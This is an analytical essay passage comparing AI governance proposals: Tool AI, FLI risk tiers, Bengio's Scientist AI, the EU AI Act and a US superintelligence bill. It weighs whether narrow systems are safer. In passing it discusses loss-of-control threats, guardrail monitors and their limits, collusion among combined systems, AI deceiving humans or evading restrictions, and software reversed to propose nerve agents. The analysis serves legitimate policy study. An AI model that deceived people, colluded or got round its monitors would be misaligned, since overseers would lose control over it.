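Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that are strong in all three, and he wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead.

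A tool in this sense could be general and highly intelligent, as long as people supervise what it does. Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight. To encourage this, he would limit the computing power that developers can use. He would also impose strict liability on developers of systems with all three properties, making them pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence. More limited systems would get a safe harbour from this rule.

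The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns the three properties into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Strong properties | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
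| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specification, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any, with more than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

AlphaFold belongs in Tier 1 because it is expert at one task but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it is general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2. Many of today's agents would probably be in Tier 3 because they are general, match experts in many fields and work for hours without supervision.

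Assigning tiers by counting a system's properties gives some odd results for accident risk. The Future of Life Institute lists MuZero, a program that learns board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2, although its worst failure is losing a game. The institute's examples of strong autonomy include financial trading bots, so Knight Capital's router would probably be in Tier 1 and need only an audit. The count doesn't include what a system controls, which largely determined how much Knight lost.

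A tier's requirements may also be much harder to meet for one system than for another. A driverless taxi that drives as well as an expert is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it would be in Tier 2 with o3. The Future of Life Institute compares the Tier 2 requirement to the rules for US nuclear plants, whose operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. They can't show this from operating history alone, because the rule of three would require about 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown, so engineers list the ways a plant could fail and combine the probabilities. A taxi company can attempt such a list for driving, but the developer of a general model would first have to list the model's uses.

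### Bengio's non-agent and Marcus's specialists

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn about generalist agents and propose giving up autonomy while keeping broad knowledge. They argue that people lose control of an AI only if it has both goals and wide abilities to pursue them, so an agent with limited abilities and few means of acting may be safe enough. A specialised agent built on a general model would have trouble meeting the limit on abilities, because it usually keeps most of the base model's abilities.

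"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes an alternative to AI agents, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

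The guardrail would still have to account for how many actions the agent takes. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of harm. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each just under the limit, could cause about 100 harmful events a day. The guardrail's risk estimates would also have to be accurate in situations nobody has tested.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, makes a more practical case in *Silicon Valley Is Investing in the Wrong A.I.*, an October 2025 *New York Times* essay. He argues that AI companies should put more of their resources into specialised tools for science, medicine and education, and cites AlphaFold as an example of what such tools can achieve. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the suggestion that money spent on them is largely wasted. But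 his case for safety depends on whether specialised tools are easier to check, not on general models being weak. Tools that predict protein structures are easier to check because laboratories can measure the right answer, but this is less clearly true of AI tutors.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law mostly defines a system's scope by its use. The EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The provider states this in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. An intended purpose is similar to an operational design domain, although the provider may describe it in much vaguer terms.

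A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, test for accuracy, design for human oversight and monitor the system after sale.

A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from these duties if it performs only "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories, and poses no significant risk. Marking recordings as suspicious, as the UK visa software did, could sound procedural despite its consequences. The Act therefore does not exempt systems that materially influence decisions or build profiles of people.

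General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" also need safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. The Act presumes this level of risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for language models is

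operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens,

so a model with 100 billion weights would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens.

The Act also covers people who change a system's purpose. If an employer takes a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The duty to test therefore falls on whoever decides on the new use, and that decision is where Wisconsin went wrong in using COMPAS at sentencing. But the rule doesn't cover someone who asks the chatbot about chest pain at home, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use from the duties of deployers.

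Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The medical model Meditron added only about 2 per cent to its base model's training text, so it would fall far below that threshold. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But Qi and colleagues found that light fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of a model's safety training, so the compute used is a poor guide to whether the original safety tests still apply.

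### Whether specialists face stricter rules

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that some specialised systems face stricter rules than general ones. A small program that ranks job applicants has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the developer of a general model below the systemic-risk threshold mainly has to provide documentation. This seems backwards if specialisation makes systems safer.

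One set of rules covers uses of AI, and the other covers models. If a company builds its recruitment product on a general model, the product has to meet the same high-risk requirements as a small specialised program, and the model's developer has duties as well. A specialised recruitment system faces strict rules because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job, and the harm is just as great when a general model makes the mistake.

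The complaint still applies where nobody declares a high-risk purpose. A general assistant may answer many questions about employment or benefits without its provider intending either use, while a specialist system that answers the same questions has a stated purpose.

For now, specialised systems benefit from the timetable. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the recruitment program does not have to meet the high-risk duties that prompted the complaint, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply to it.

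### Precursor traits in a US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would set its limit on AI systems according to their ability. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

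*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

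An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It could therefore cover a model that matches people at many tasks without exceeding them at most.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of them: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear,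 chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because the sponsors' own press release attributes two of these traits to current models. The sponsors might accept that, since they want a pause. Narrow systems raise a different problem, because a system can have any of these traits without being general. A poker program bluffs, which is a way of deceiving humans. An adaptive factory controller adjusts its own settings. A program that only designs molecules might help someone design a chemical weapon. A court would probably not ban the poker program, since bluffing at cards is very unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but the molecule designer is a harder case.

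According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The summary by Sanders and Casar contains no exemption for narrow systems, though the compute threshold would spare most of them from the pause. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the limit. But the threshold measures the size of the training run, so a future protein model could cross it even if it could do nothing outside biology.

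### Which premises the proposals need

The table compares each proposal with the four senses of "narrow" (training, ability, use and means of acting) and the five premises behind the claim that narrow systems are safer.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Use and means | The task can be tested; people use the system only for its task; failures do limited harm |
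| Aguirre's Tool AI | Ability or means, depending on which property is weak | Failures do limited harm |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Ability and means | The task can be tested; failures of lower tiers do limited harm |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Means | Failures do limited harm, even when people act on its answers |
| Marcus's specialised tools | Training, and through it ability | The task can be tested; the system can do only its task |
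| EU high-risk rules | Use | The task can be tested; conditions stay as they were; people use the system only for its task |
| US bill | Ability | The system lacks the listed abilities; failures of permitted systems do limited harm |

Only the EU rules deal directly with changing conditions, by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The proposals address exposure even less. The Tier 4 cap on operations per second might limit it if the cap applied to all copies of a model together, but none of the other proposals would stop a permitted tool from reaching a billion people.

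### Joining specialised systems together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith accepts that specialised systems are easier to control, other things being equal, but points out that people may combine them into something with the abilities that make general agents dangerous. A company could connect separate systems for planning, writing code, searching the web and making payments. A regulator that approved each system separately might never examine the combination.

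Checking the connections soon becomes a large job. With *n* systems there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, which comes to 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred, before counting larger groups.

Drexler replies that a collection of systems need not behave like one agent with one goal, and that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt. Separate services are easier to monitor, because engineers can record what passes between them, while the steps inside one large network are very hard to read. The evidence on collusion is mixed. The simulated pricing programs colluded, but in Vaid's experiments the spread of cheating depended on the model. Disrupting collusion may therefore take more work than Drexler expected, although the choice of components clearly matters.

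### Cost and performance

Even people who think specialised systems are safer may not buy them. Suppose a separate tool for each task costs *F* to develop, while a general model costs *G* once and then *a* to adapt to each task. For *k* tasks, the general model is cheaper overall if

*k* > *G* / (*F* − *a*).

If a general model costs $1 billion to build and $100,000 to adapt to each task, while a narrow system costs $10 million per task, the general model is cheaper for more than 101 tasks. A company with only one task also tends to choose the general model, because the developer has already paid to build it and spreads that cost over many customers.

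The general model may also perform better. In 2023, Harsha Nori and co-authors at Microsoft used carefully designed prompts to get GPT-4 to answer 90.2 per cent of a set of US medical exam questions correctly. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 per cent. Specialising a model therefore doesn't guarantee better answers in its speciality. But Med-PaLM 2 was itself built on a general model, so the comparison provides little evidence about systems trained only on medicine, and exam scores are a weak guide to how well a model helps patients.

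Defenders of narrow systems can reply that market prices leave out the cost of accidents. Suppose a general model is one cent cheaper per use than a narrow one but causes one additional serious accident per million uses, at a cost of $50,000. That adds five cents of expected harm to each use, so a buyer will choose the narrow model only if they have to pay for accidents.

Liability can correct this, but it will favour the general model if that model makes fewer serious mistakes. Ordinary liability depends on the harm that systems actually cause, whereas a safe harbour for limited systems, such as Aguirre's, is based on the assumption that they are safer.

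### Tools and agents

Proposals to restrict a system's ability to act also conflict with demand for systems that act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a route but does not drive the car. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users and companies would move on to systems that act for them.

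His first reason is that waiting for a person is slow. If software needs one second to make a suggestion and a person needs 30 to approve it, together they complete about 116 actions an hour, while the software alone could complete 3,600. His second is that agents can become more capable than tools because, unlike a tool that only receives data, they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the effort.

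The market has largely gone as Gwern predicted, and the leading AI companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. But he was forecasting demand, and demand for agents doesn't make them safe or oblige governments to allow them. Aguirre's liability rules and compute caps are meant to change these incentives. Drexler also expects little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. That is plausible where a decision takes weeks and a few hours of human review add little delay, but not in share trading, where decisions are made much faster.

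Even there, adding an automatic stop of the kind Knight lacked can limit an agent's authority while keeping much of its speed.

### Dangerous specialists

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of the one task they perform. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and co-authors at a small US drug company reported reversing the scoring in their molecule-design software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. This demonstrated possible misuse, but the software was narrow by most definitions and would probably fall in Tier 0 or Tier 1.

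Supporters of Tool AI don't deny such dangers. *Keep the Future Human* argues that societies can govern the risks of tools as they govern those of other powerful technologies, but might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence. This is a reasonable way to rank the worst cases, but it means that rules against generality have to work alongside each industry's ordinary safety rules, which can also fail, as they did with Knight's router and the 737 MAX.
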